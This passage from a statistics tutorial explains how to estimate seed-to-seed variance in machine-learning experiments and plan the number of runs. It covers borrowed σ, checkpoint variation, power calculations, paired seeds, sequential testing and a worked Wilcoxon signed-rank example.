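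A borrowed σ should come from the same benchmark. Allen-Zhu found that most benchmark accuracies varied greatly over eight pretraining seeds, while HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was relatively stable, so a σ from HellaSwag would be too small for the others. An average over benchmarks can also hide a noisy test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the baseline's score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points across three seeds, and the measured effect of the new training stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed. The new stage's large gains on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, appeared with all three seeds.

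The training settings should match too. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the seed-to-seed spread of validation loss was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches.

A published spread is itself uncertain. The 0.0082 reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute* comes from only five runs, so the true σ in that setting could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024.

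### Measuring on a smaller model

When there isn't enough compute for ten runs of the full model, there may be enough for ten runs of a model a tenth of the size. The small model's σ can overestimate or underestimate the large model's, depending on what is measured.

For validation loss, a σ estimated from smaller models or shorter runs is probably too high. The OpenEuroLLM study found that the noise in loss estimates fell as models grew and trained on more tokens. Evidence from models' predicted word probabilities is consistent with this. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of differently seeded models differed during training. The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never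 did. A σ that is too high makes a paper miss some real findings but does not create false ones.

Benchmark scores don't follow this pattern reliably. In *PolyPythias*, the only two outlier runs, both with sudden spikes in the training loss, were at 410 million parameters, the largest size. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would fall there about once in 27 times, so this suggests but doesn't establish that they are more common in larger models. Someone who had measured σ on the 40 smaller models would have seen no such run. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the two bad runs using patterns learned from the weights of models as small as 31 million parameters, but only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. That is too late to save much compute, and the method doesn't provide an estimate of σ in advance.

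Jordan gives a sharper counterexample from 2023, with older models. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs each on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for the smaller version of the language model BERT and 2.24 for the larger. An estimate from ten runs of the smaller version would have been almost three times too low for the larger one.

### Using the last checkpoints of a single run

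A model's score varies from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, one 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints. Measuring this variation requires no extra training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether this variation can replace repeated runs.

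Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, using 23,000 GPU hours. For each benchmark, they divided the standard deviation between runs by the average score and compared the result with the same quantity over the last checkpoints of a run. The two correlated closely across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. They concluded that the variation between checkpoints is a reasonable estimate of modelling noise when repeated runs would take too much compute.

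This is good evidence that the wobble identifies the noisy benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the size of σ. If seed noise were always exactly three times the wobble, R² would be 1, but using the wobble as σ would still underestimate seed noise by a factor of three.

There is also a reason to expect the wobble to be too small. Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before they computed the seed noise, which removes most of the wobble and leaves the lasting differences between runs. A paper usually publishes the score of one final checkpoint, which contains both. If the two parts are independent, their variances add:

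σ² = (lasting difference between runs)² + (wobble)².

When the parts are equal, the wobble alone is 29% below σ. It can fall much further below if the learning rate drops to nearly zero at the end, because the weights then hardly move between checkpoints, even if separate runs would differ widely. So it is best to treat the wobble as a lower bound on σ. A laboratory could measure the ratio of σ to wobble once, on a model small enough to retrain several times, and multiply a larger model's wobble by that ratio. This might work well, but the twenty runs do not test it because they all used the same model size.

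Estimating the wobble also takes a fair number of checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, estimates from five checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model fell within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value 44% of the time, and estimates from twenty did 98% of the time. The 98% is too high because the twenty checkpoints were drawn from the same thirty. For twenty independent values, the chi-squared distribution gives about 78%, and neighbouring checkpoints are probably not independent.

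Readers can easily confuse variation across checkpoints with variation across seeds. An ablation table in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* gives each effect's standard deviation across checkpoints, which doesn't measure variation across seeds. One effect, an improvement in recalling text word for word, disappeared in one of three seeds. The paper sensibly calls this effect comparable in size to checkpoint variance and bases its conclusion on other configurations where the gain was stable.

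Re-evaluating the same saved weights also takes little compute, but it captures even less of the run-to-run noise. Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved agent three times with fresh random numbers. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the agent with memory and 37% for the one without, so a standard deviation based on re-evaluation alone would have been 0.4 and 0.6 times the true σ. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no verdict, and replaying changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs.

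### The part of σ that comes from a finite test set

One part of σ can be calculated from a single run. It comes from the borderline test images described in the opening section, which some runs get right and others get wrong. Its size follows from a property called calibration. Suppose that, among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage. For a task with two classes, Jordan proved that the expected variance of the test score between runs is then approximately

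error rate / (2 × number of test items) + variance in true error rate.

The first term needs only the error rate and the size of the test set. For a classifier with a 10% error rate on 2,000 items, the term is √(0.10/4,000), or 0.5 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Even without the second term, it predicted the measured standard deviations almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

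With more than two classes, there is only a lower bound on the variance between runs, which is the error rate divided by the product of the number of items and the number of classes. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 network, which has a 5.6% error rate, this bound gives a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half of the measured 0.149. The binomial formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.23, which is too high. It treats every image as equally uncertain, but nearly all runs agree on most images.

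The formula does not account for real differences in quality between runs. For the two BERT models, Jordan estimated that true accuracy on MRPC had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Subtracting the squares of these figures from the total variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.8 points due to the test set for both models. A calculation based on the test set would therefore have come close to σ for the smaller model but missed most of it for the larger. The formula has the same problem with short training. After four passes through CIFAR-10, borderline images explained a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56.

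The first term is still useful as a floor. If three runs of a two-class model give an *s* far below it, they probably agreed by chance, and the floor is the better guess for σ.

### The smallest gap that single runs can support

Suppose σ is known and each method has one run. Each score varies with variance σ², so the gap between two equally good methods has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ. A normal variable is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero 5% of the time, so the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level is

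1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ.

For σ = 0.3 points, this is 0.83 points. For the opening CIFAR-10 case, with a borrowed σ of 0.20, it is 0.55 points, slightly more than the observed gap of 0.5.

If the baseline has *m* runs, its mean has variance σ²/*m*, and the threshold becomes 1.96 × √(1 + 1/*m*) × σ. With five baseline runs and σ = 0.3, it is 0.64 points. Each additional baseline run lowers the threshold by less, and never below 1.96σ (0.59 points here), because the new method's single run still has its full variance.

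These figures hold only if σ is known accurately, for example from dozens of earlier runs of the same setup. When *s* comes from a few runs, a value from Student's *t* distribution replaces 1.96 to allow for the error in *s*. For five runs, which give 4 degrees of freedom, it is 2.78. If *s* = 0.3 comes from the five baseline runs, the threshold is 2.78 × √1.2 × 0.3, or 0.91 points.

| Baseline runs, against one run of the new method | Threshold if σ = 0.3 is known | Threshold if *s* = 0.3 comes from those runs |
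|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | none |
| 2 | 0.72 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Two baseline runs are nearly useless for this purpose, since the gap would have to be almost five points. Pooling can reduce the required gap. If *s* = 0.3 is a pooled estimate with 12 degrees of freedom, as in the table of six methods above, two single runs need to differ by 0.92 points.

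Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, derived the threshold for comparing two single-seed scores when *s* comes from five separate runs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. Chanin ran each test in a standard suite five times on one fixed autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed. The resulting threshold is 2.78 × √2 × *s*, or 3.93*s*.

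| What the test measures | Mean score | *s* | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding concepts with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Describing features in words | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Finding concepts with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Removing a false association, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disabling one concept only, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

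In the last row the threshold is nearly as large as the score, so a single-seed comparison on that test could detect only a very large difference. The values of *s* also differed between autoencoders by up to a factor of about two, so the thresholds are rules of thumb for autoencoders other than the one Chanin tested.

They also cover only the randomness of the test. Chanin separately trained four variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each, and on several tests a different variant won with each training seed. A claim that one variant is better than another needs an *s* calculated from retrained models, which gives a higher threshold.

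Chanin extends the formula to *S* seeds per autoencoder by replacing √2 with √(2/*S*) and using 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27*s* for three seeds and 1.46*s* for five. Chanin's own examples, about 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, are too low because they leave out a factor of √2.

### When the new method is noisier than the baseline

Every threshold above that estimates noise from the baseline assumes that the new method has the same σ. Many ordinary changes to training break this assumption. Jordan found that removing data augmentation from CIFAR-10 training and removing 80% of the training data each lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times larger without augmentation than with less data. Doubling the best learning rate raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

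False positives become much more common when the new method is noisier than the baseline. Suppose the new method is equally good on average but has twice the baseline's σ. With five baseline runs and the threshold of 3.04*s* (0.91 points), its single run will cross the threshold in either direction about 21% of the time, not 5%. If its σ is 2.8 times the baseline's, the ratio between the two BERT models, the rate is about 34%. If the new method varies less than the baseline, the threshold is stricter than necessary.

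A few extra runs of the new method would not establish whether it is as noisy as the baseline. With three runs of the new method and five of the baseline, the new method's *s* has to be about 3.3 times the baseline's before the standard F-test for unequal variances is significant at the 5% level. Evidence from similar methods is usually more informative than these few runs, especially if the change involves the learning rate, the batch size or the model size.

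Run-to-run noise is hardest to estimate from few runs when a method occasionally collapses. For example, a new method might score 2 points above the baseline in two runs out of three and 6 points below it in the third, making it 0.67 points worse on average. A single run would still show a gap of about +2 points two times out of three, well above the 0.91 points that seemed necessary based on five baseline runs with little variation.

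## Deciding how many runs to buy and whether to share seeds

Researchers can work out how many runs a comparison needs before starting any, if they estimate the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, and choose the smallest gap they want to detect, Δ. Detecting a gap of 0.5σ takes about sixteen times as many runs as detecting a gap of 2σ.

### The number of runs for 80% power

Suppose each of two methods has *n* runs and the same known σ. The difference between their means then has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), and it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is Δ, the observed difference varies around Δ. It passes the threshold 80% of the time when Δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it, so

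Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs per method:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² = 15.7 σ²/Δ².

If σ is 5 points, slightly more than the 4.4 measured for the Greek reasoning model, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power requires 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. For 90% power, the constant rises from 15.7 to 21.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos seem to have used 90% power, since a constant of 21.0 with σ = 4.4 reproduces their 11 seeds for a 6.3-point effect and 40 for a 3.2-point effect. At 80% power, the same effects would require 8 and 30 seeds.

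The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs. This adds about one run per method to the examples above, raising them to 17, 45 and 100. The correction matters more when runs are few. For a gap of 2σ, the formula gives four runs per method, but a t-test needs six, since five give just under 80% power (79%). The table uses the t distribution throughout.

| Runs per method | Gap detected 80% of the time | If σ = 0.2 points | If σ = 5 points | Power for a gap of 1σ |
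|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07σ | 0.61 | 15.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 2.02σ | 0.40 | 10.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.32σ | 0.26 | 6.6 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.74σ | 0.15 | 3.7 | 97% |

The tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes ten seeds as a practical minimum and thirty as comfortable. According to the table, ten seeds are plenty to detect a gap of 2σ but detect a gap of 1σ only about half the time, so the number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap.

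The gaps in the second column are larger than the observed gaps needed for significance. With three runs per method, an observed gap of 2.27*s* is significant, but if the true gap is 2.27σ, the result will fall below the threshold by chance in a little under half of all experiments.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose σ is known, each method has three runs, and the true gap is 1σ. Only observed gaps above 1.6σ are significant, so every significant result in favour of the better method overstates its advantage by at least 60%.

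### Planning from a pilot

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, used a pilot study to decide how many runs they needed to compare two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. Five runs per variant gave mean rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 had a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that five runs per variant had a 49% chance of detecting a difference of that size and that ten runs had an 81% chance. Ten runs per variant then gave a difference of 1,633 and a p-value of 0.0037.

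Their power figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 13 runs per variant.

The plan was also risky because it used the gap measured in the pilot as the gap to detect. That gap had a standard error of about 745, so the true gap could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would then have taken about 47 runs. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap worth claiming, whatever the pilot shows.

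A pilot can also underestimate σ. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a comparison needs 17 runs per method, but a pilot whose *s* is 40% too low would lead to only seven. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates σ by at least that much, and seven runs would give a power of just under a half. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation prescribes. Few deep-learning projects have the compute for 20 pilot runs. An alternative is to use a pooled or borrowed estimate of σ, repeat the calculation for the low and high ends of its plausible range, and check whether the budget covers the runs needed at the high end.

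### When the spread comes from failed runs

The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but sometimes most of the spread comes from occasional failures. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision networks on scenes chosen by a search program for their difficulty, and scored each network by the largest error that a stronger search could find. On three of the four tasks, all five runs of their method beat all five runs of every baseline. On the fourth, estimating the angles of a curved surface, their method had a mean worst error of 27°, against 37° to 43° for the three closest baselines, but none of these differences was significant (p = 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15). Four of their method's runs scored between 19.1° and 28.3°, and the fifth scored 44.3°.

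To estimate the power of this comparison, Nugent and Deng rescaled the observed scores so that each baseline's errors were 1.5 times the new method's. They drew thousands of simulated experiments from the rescaled scores and applied the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their scores. The power was 0.33 with five seeds per method, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen.

These figures follow from how many failed runs are drawn. One of the five observed runs failed, and a single failure makes the five-run test non-significant. Five random draws avoid the failed run with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The ten-run test stays significant if at most two runs fail, which has probability 0.68, and the fifteen-run test if at most four fail, which has probability 0.84. The power therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rate, and these five runs give a 95% interval for that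 rate of about 1% to 72%.

The two researchers then repeated the comparison with fifteen seeds. The mean worst error was again 27°, two of the fifteen runs exceeded 40°, and the new method beat every baseline with p-values of 0.002 or less. The original non-significant result was a false negative. If the true failure rate is two in fifteen, the five-seed test had a power of about 0.49.

For a method that sometimes fails, simulating the planned test at several plausible failure rates is better than putting σ into a formula.

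### Requiring the better method to win often enough

A common alternative to a test is to require a fixed lead, such as the size of a typical published improvement. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this rule using the means and variances they had measured on five tasks. They set the required lead at about 2σ, the average published improvement on those tasks. With one run per method, the rule declared a winner in about 10% of comparisons where there was no real improvement and missed about 75% of improvements large enough to matter.

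Averaging 50 runs per method with the same 2σ threshold lowered false positives below 5% but raised false negatives to about 90%. False negatives rose because averaging reduced the noise that had pushed some smaller real gains over the threshold. In a t-test, the threshold falls as the number of runs grows, so more runs increase its power.

"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" proposes a rule based on the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B, written P(A > B). This probability is 0.5 if the methods are equal. A researcher trains both methods on *n* matched pairs of seeds and data splits, calculates the share of pairs that A wins, and resamples the pairs to get a confidence interval. The researcher concludes that A is better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. In the paper's simulation, this rule gave about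 5% false positives and 30% false negatives.

For normal scores with equal spread, P(A > B) is 0.75 when the true gap is 0.95σ. The threshold therefore corresponds to a gap of roughly one standard deviation, whatever the units of the metric. At that gap, users would see the better method lose in one rerun out of four.

The rule is weaker than it looks because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75. Suppose A wins 20 of 29 pairs. The estimate is 0.69 and the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, so A passes even though the estimate is below 0.75. Passing means that the data favour A and do not rule out a 0.75 probability of A winning, but it does not establish that the probability is that high.

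The recommended number of runs comes from a standard approximation for the Mann-Whitney test. With one-sided false positives and false negatives both limited to 5%, it is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6 × (0.75 − 0.5)²) = 28.9,

or 29 runs per method, 58 trainings in all. Much of this cost comes from the demand for 95% power. At 80% power the same formula gives 17. Smaller thresholds quickly become impractical, with 181 runs per method for a probability of 0.6 and 722 for 0.55.

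The formula is for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, but the rule counts wins only within the *n* matched pairs and so discards information. Unless matching makes the wins more consistent, the rule needs about 40 pairs to achieve the same error rates.

P(A > B) also does not measure the size of wins and losses. A method that gains 0.1 points in four runs out of five and loses 10 points in the fifth has a P(A > B) of about 0.8 but a much lower mean. If training can collapse, a paper also needs to report the mean or the failure rate.

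### Varying more random choices at no extra cost

A project limited to five runs can still choose what varies between them. Many papers vary only the initial weights and keep the same data order, train-test split and augmentations. If those fixed choices happen to raise or lower the score, they do so in all five runs, and averaging cannot remove the effect.

If *r* is the correlation that the fixed choices create between runs of the same method, the mean of *k* runs has variance

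σ²/*k* + *r*σ²(*k* − 1)/*k*.

Here σ² includes the variance from the fixed choices. The first term shrinks as you add runs, but the second grows towards *r*σ². With *r* = 0.3, ten runs estimate the method's average score about as precisely as 2.7 fully independent runs, and a thousand runs only about as precisely as 3.3.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured this effect against an ideal experiment that redraws everything, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied only the initial weights, up to 100 runs gave no more precision than two ideal runs, even on the task where this worked best. Varying only the data split matched the precision of two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying every source except the hyperparameter search matched two to 100. Each option takes the same number of trainings, so varying more sources improves precision without additional training.

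The scores from such an experiment look noisier because each run has its own split and data order. This raises *s* but lowers the error in the mean. A paper that fixes these choices reports a smaller ± figure but gives a less accurate estimate of the method's performance.

The argument applies only to choices the claim is meant to generalise over. If the claim is about an official benchmark with a fixed test set, replacing that test set would change the claim being tested. But the data order, augmentation and dropout are still arbitrary, and there is rarely a reason to hold them constant across all runs.

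### Pairing runs by seed

Two methods can share random choices within each pair of runs and vary them between pairs. For example, the first runs of the baseline and the new method might both use seed 1, their second runs seed 2, and so on. If a seed raises both methods' scores, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared gain.

Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores in a pair. If both methods have the same σ, the paired difference has variance

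2σ²(1 − ρ).

With no correlation this is 2σ², as for unrelated runs. At ρ = 0.5 the variance is half as large, and at ρ = 0.9 it is a tenth. A negative correlation makes it larger. (An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. The correct value is the square root of the sum of their squares. With equal spreads, their version overstates the unpaired noise by 41% and makes pairing look better than it is.)

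A paired t-test needs about 15.7(1 − ρ)σ²/Δ² pairs for 80% power, plus about two more to account for the t distribution. To detect a gap of 1σ, that is 18 pairs if ρ is 0, 10 if ρ is 0.5 and 4 if ρ is 0.9. An unpaired test needs 17 runs per method for the same gap.

At ρ = 0, the paired test needs more runs than the unpaired test because it has fewer degrees of freedom. Two groups of *n* runs give 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom, but *n* differences give only *n* − 1. This makes the paired test's t multiplier larger, so pairing narrows the confidence interval only when the correlation is high enough to offset the increase. The break-even correlation is 1 minus the squared ratio of the unpaired multiplier to the paired one.

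| Runs per method | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | Pairing narrows the interval if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 12.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.04 |

Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, reasoning that it does no harm even when it doesn't help. With 30 runs, it does almost no harm, but with three runs and no correlation, the paired interval is typically 55% wider than the unpaired one.

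Sharing seeds and analysing the results as pairs are separate decisions. An unpaired test on runs with shared seeds is more cautious than it needs to be if ρ is positive, but its false-positive rate is too high if ρ is negative. Researchers should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the scores, because trying both and reporting the lower p-value adds false positives. Three pairs give almost no information about ρ, so the choice has to rest on earlier experiments with similar methods.

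### When a shared seed makes scores move together

The highest measured correlations come from a simulated economy. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used reinforcement learning to train a government policy in a simulator with 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The correlation between the two versions' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across three training objectives and two outcomes, output per head and wealth inequality.

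Under one objective, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. A paired analysis gave a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction. An unpaired analysis of the same 44 runs gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which includes zero.

Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only adjusts the policy within it. The learned policies partly support this. In output per head, the gap between the two policies trained with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the gap between policies trained with different seeds. In wealth inequality it was 50 to 70%, so the effect was much weaker.

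The paper also claims that pairing has no drawback when the correlation is zero. This is true for the variance of the estimate. It is nearly true for the interval with 22 pairs, which is 3% wider because pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, but it is not true with only three seeds.

Sharing seeds barely reduced the variation in Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without memory, which have different architectures. Each seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random numbers used to choose actions. The published seed counts imply that the paired difference in final success had a standard deviation of about 11.6 points, compared with 12.0 for unrelated runs. The correlation between paired runs was therefore only about 0.05, which is too low to make pairing worthwhile at any run count in the table except 30, where pairing makes almost no difference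 either way.

These two cases fit the plausible idea that a shared seed helps most when both methods use the same network, start from the same weights, see the same data in the same order and differ only slightly. Different architectures cannot share all their initial weights, and the same data order may suit one and not the other. But Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change shows that even when two almost identical methods share a seed, the random variation in their results can be unrelated.

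Runs with the same seed can diverge before their methods differ. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of image classifiers trained on the same seed in two ways: ordinary training and a method that stops learning from examples the network has mastered. According to the published algorithm, the method excludes no examples during the first 30 passes through the data, yet the two sets of weights were already far apart after 20. Rounding noise or a different use of random numbers could explain this. An identical seed number therefore does not ensure identical training, although the runs' scores may still be correlated when their weights are far apart.

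Some of these mismatches are avoidable. If a program draws all its random numbers from one sequence, a method with an extra layer uses more of them for its initial weights, which changes everything drawn afterwards, including the data order. Separate generators for initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout prevent this. Bouthillier and colleagues' version of PyTorch had only one global generator for the model, so they seeded it once for the initial weights and again for dropout. They also got different results on different GPU models, so both runs in a pair should use the same one.

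Sharing a data split probably correlates two methods' scores more reliably than sharing initial weights. An easy test split raises both scores, and data sampling was the largest source of variance in the five tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues measured. If the split accounts for half of each method's variance and affects both equally, the correlation ρ is 0.5, which is high enough to make pairing worthwhile with five or more pairs.

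### Spending a fixed number of runs

The simplest way to get more runs per comparison is to compare fewer variants. Suppose a project has enough compute for 24 runs. With eight variants, each gets three runs, and a comparison of two variants can detect a gap of 3.1σ with 80% power. With four variants the detectable gap is 1.8σ, and with two it is 1.2σ. Pooling the noise estimate over all eight variants would lower the detectable gap in the first design to about 2.4σ if the variants are equally noisy.

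Papers often use their extra runs for ablations, which remove one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. A factorial design uses the same runs more efficiently. Three components that can each be on or off make eight combinations, and three runs of each take 24 runs. The researcher estimates each component's effect by comparing the 12 runs that have it with the 12 that do not, so every run contributes to all three estimates. Effects of about 1.2σ or larger are detectable. However, each estimate averages over the settings of the other two components, so it may mislead if a component helps only in combination with another.

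Using a smaller model is another way to fit in more runs. If a model takes a tenth of the compute, ten runs of it use as much as one run of the full model, but the replicated claim is then about the small model. A single pair of runs at full size can show whether the gap still has the same sign, but it adds little evidence about the gap's size, and σ may differ between the two scales.

Giving the two methods different numbers of runs has only a modest benefit. With *a* runs of one method and *b* of the other, the difference between the means has variance σ²(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If the new method takes four times as much compute per run, the best split gives the baseline twice as many runs. A budget of 20 baseline-sized runs is enough for four runs of each method, with a variance of 0.50σ², or three of the new method and eight of the baseline, with a variance of 0.46σ². If one method is noisier,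 the number of runs for each should also scale with its standard deviation.

The gain is similar when several new methods share one baseline. With four new methods and 25 runs in total, running the baseline and each new method five times gives every comparison a variance of 0.40σ². Running the baseline nine times and each new method four times lowers the variance to 0.36σ². All four comparisons depend on the same baseline runs, so if those runs are unluckily poor, every new method looks better than it is. The extra baseline runs also have no matching runs of the new methods, so the researcher has to leave them out of an ordinary paired test.

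Sometimes the compute should go to evaluation. Reveron-Fonseca separated real differences between training runs from evaluation noise and calculated how many paired seeds each metric would need.

| Metric and true gap | One evaluation per run | Three evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Final success, 5 points | 43 seeds | 36 seeds |
| Final success, 10 points | 11 seeds | 9 seeds |
| Share of runs that learned the task, 10 points | 93 seeds | 46 seeds |
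| Area under the learning curve, 5 points | 9 seeds | 8 seeds |

Training took five to six minutes per run, and three re-evaluations took about one minute. Repeating the evaluation was therefore an efficient way to improve the yes-or-no verdict, which was mostly evaluation noise, but it helped little with measuring final success. Estimating the gap to within 5 points required 21 seeds on the fixed set of 64 maps and 178 if the result had to hold for new maps. For that broader claim, adding test maps would have helped more than adding seeds.

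These counts are slightly too low because they come from the normal approximation, and the smallest is the most misleading. The calculation gives three seeds for a 20-point gap in final success, but a paired t-test would detect that gap only about 40% of the time with three pairs and needs five pairs for 80% power.

The number of runs needed depends on Δ/σ, so a less noisy metric doesn't help if it shrinks the difference between the methods by at least the same proportion. In the last row of the table, the area under the learning curve needs only nine seeds for a 5-point gap, but the observed gap between the agents was 5.8 points on that metric and 25.1 points on final success. Relative to its spread, the gap in final success was nearly twice as large.

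### Adding runs after looking at the results

Adding seeds and retesting when the p-value is just above 0.05 makes a false positive more likely. If scores are normally distributed and seeds are added in equal batches, with a test after each batch, two equally good methods will appear to differ at some point in about 8% of experiments with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Someone who keeps adding seeds until p falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result, even if the methods are identical.

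Running a fresh replication after a non-significant result limits the added risk of a false positive but does not remove it, because two separate tests at the 5% level have about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Nugent and Deng repeated their comparison for this reason. The added risk hardly matters in their case, since the second set of p-values was 0.002 or lower and they reported both sets, but it would matter if the replication had given a p-value of 0.04.

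Significant results need the same caution. Colas and colleagues show two learning curves from the same algorithm, each from five seeds, that differ with a p-value of 0.031, which is a false positive.

Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, allow early stopping without extra false positives. The researcher fixes the number of tests and the batch sizes in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each test. For two equally spaced tests, Pocock's design, a standard choice, requires a p-value below 0.029 at each. A researcher planning for a gap of 1σ could train ten runs per method and stop if p is below 0.029. Otherwise, they would train ten more per method and apply the same threshold to all twenty runs per method.

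If the true gap is 1σ, this project stops after the first batch about 46% of the time and uses about 15 runs per method on average, compared with 17 for a single test of similar power. The design saves compute when the gap is large, but if the methods are equal it nearly always uses all 20 runs per method, slightly more than the single test. The O'Brien-Fleming design sets a much stricter threshold at the first test (0.005) and leaves the second almost unchanged (0.048), which suits a project that expects to use its full budget.

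These thresholds assume approximately normal scores and are less exact with very small batches. Dividing 0.05 by the number of planned tests is cruder and loses some power, but it keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5% for any valid test and any batch sizes. Stopping early because a method looks hopeless also lowers power, but it doesn't raise the false-positive rate.

AdaStop applies group-sequential testing to comparisons of several reinforcement-learning agents. It trains a small batch of seeds for each agent and compares the agents with permutation tests, which check how often randomly reassigning the scores would produce a gap as large as the observed one. It then trains more seeds only for agents whose comparisons are still undecided. Its thresholds are adjusted for both the repeated tests and the number of agents. The compute saved on clear-cut comparisons can go to close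 ones, which require more seeds.

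## Running the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on three to ten runs

Suppose a researcher trains a baseline and a new method with the same five seeds, and the new method scores higher every time, by 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 points. Researchers often test paired differences like these with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar recommended for comparisons over many datasets. It does not assume normally distributed scores, which is attractive when there are too few runs to check that assumption. But with five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so this researcher cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gains are.

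### The test by hand on five pairs

The researcher first ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs.

| Difference | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 15. There are no negative differences, so their rank sum is 0. The test uses the smaller sum, which is 0.

If the methods do not differ, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size. The five signs then behave like tosses of a fair coin, with 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. The next table lists all 32. Each set of ranks in the second column stands for two sign patterns, one in which the differences with those ranks are negative and the rest positive, and one with every sign reversed.

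| Smaller rank sum | Ranks that make up the smaller sum | Patterns | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 1 | {1} | 2 | 4/32 = 0.125 |
| 2 | {2} | 2 | 6/32 = 0.1875 |
| 3 | {3}, {1, 2} | 4 | 10/32 = 0.3125 |
| 4 | {4}, {1, 3} | 4 | 14/32 = 0.4375 |
| 5 | {5}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} | 6 | 20/32 = 0.625 |
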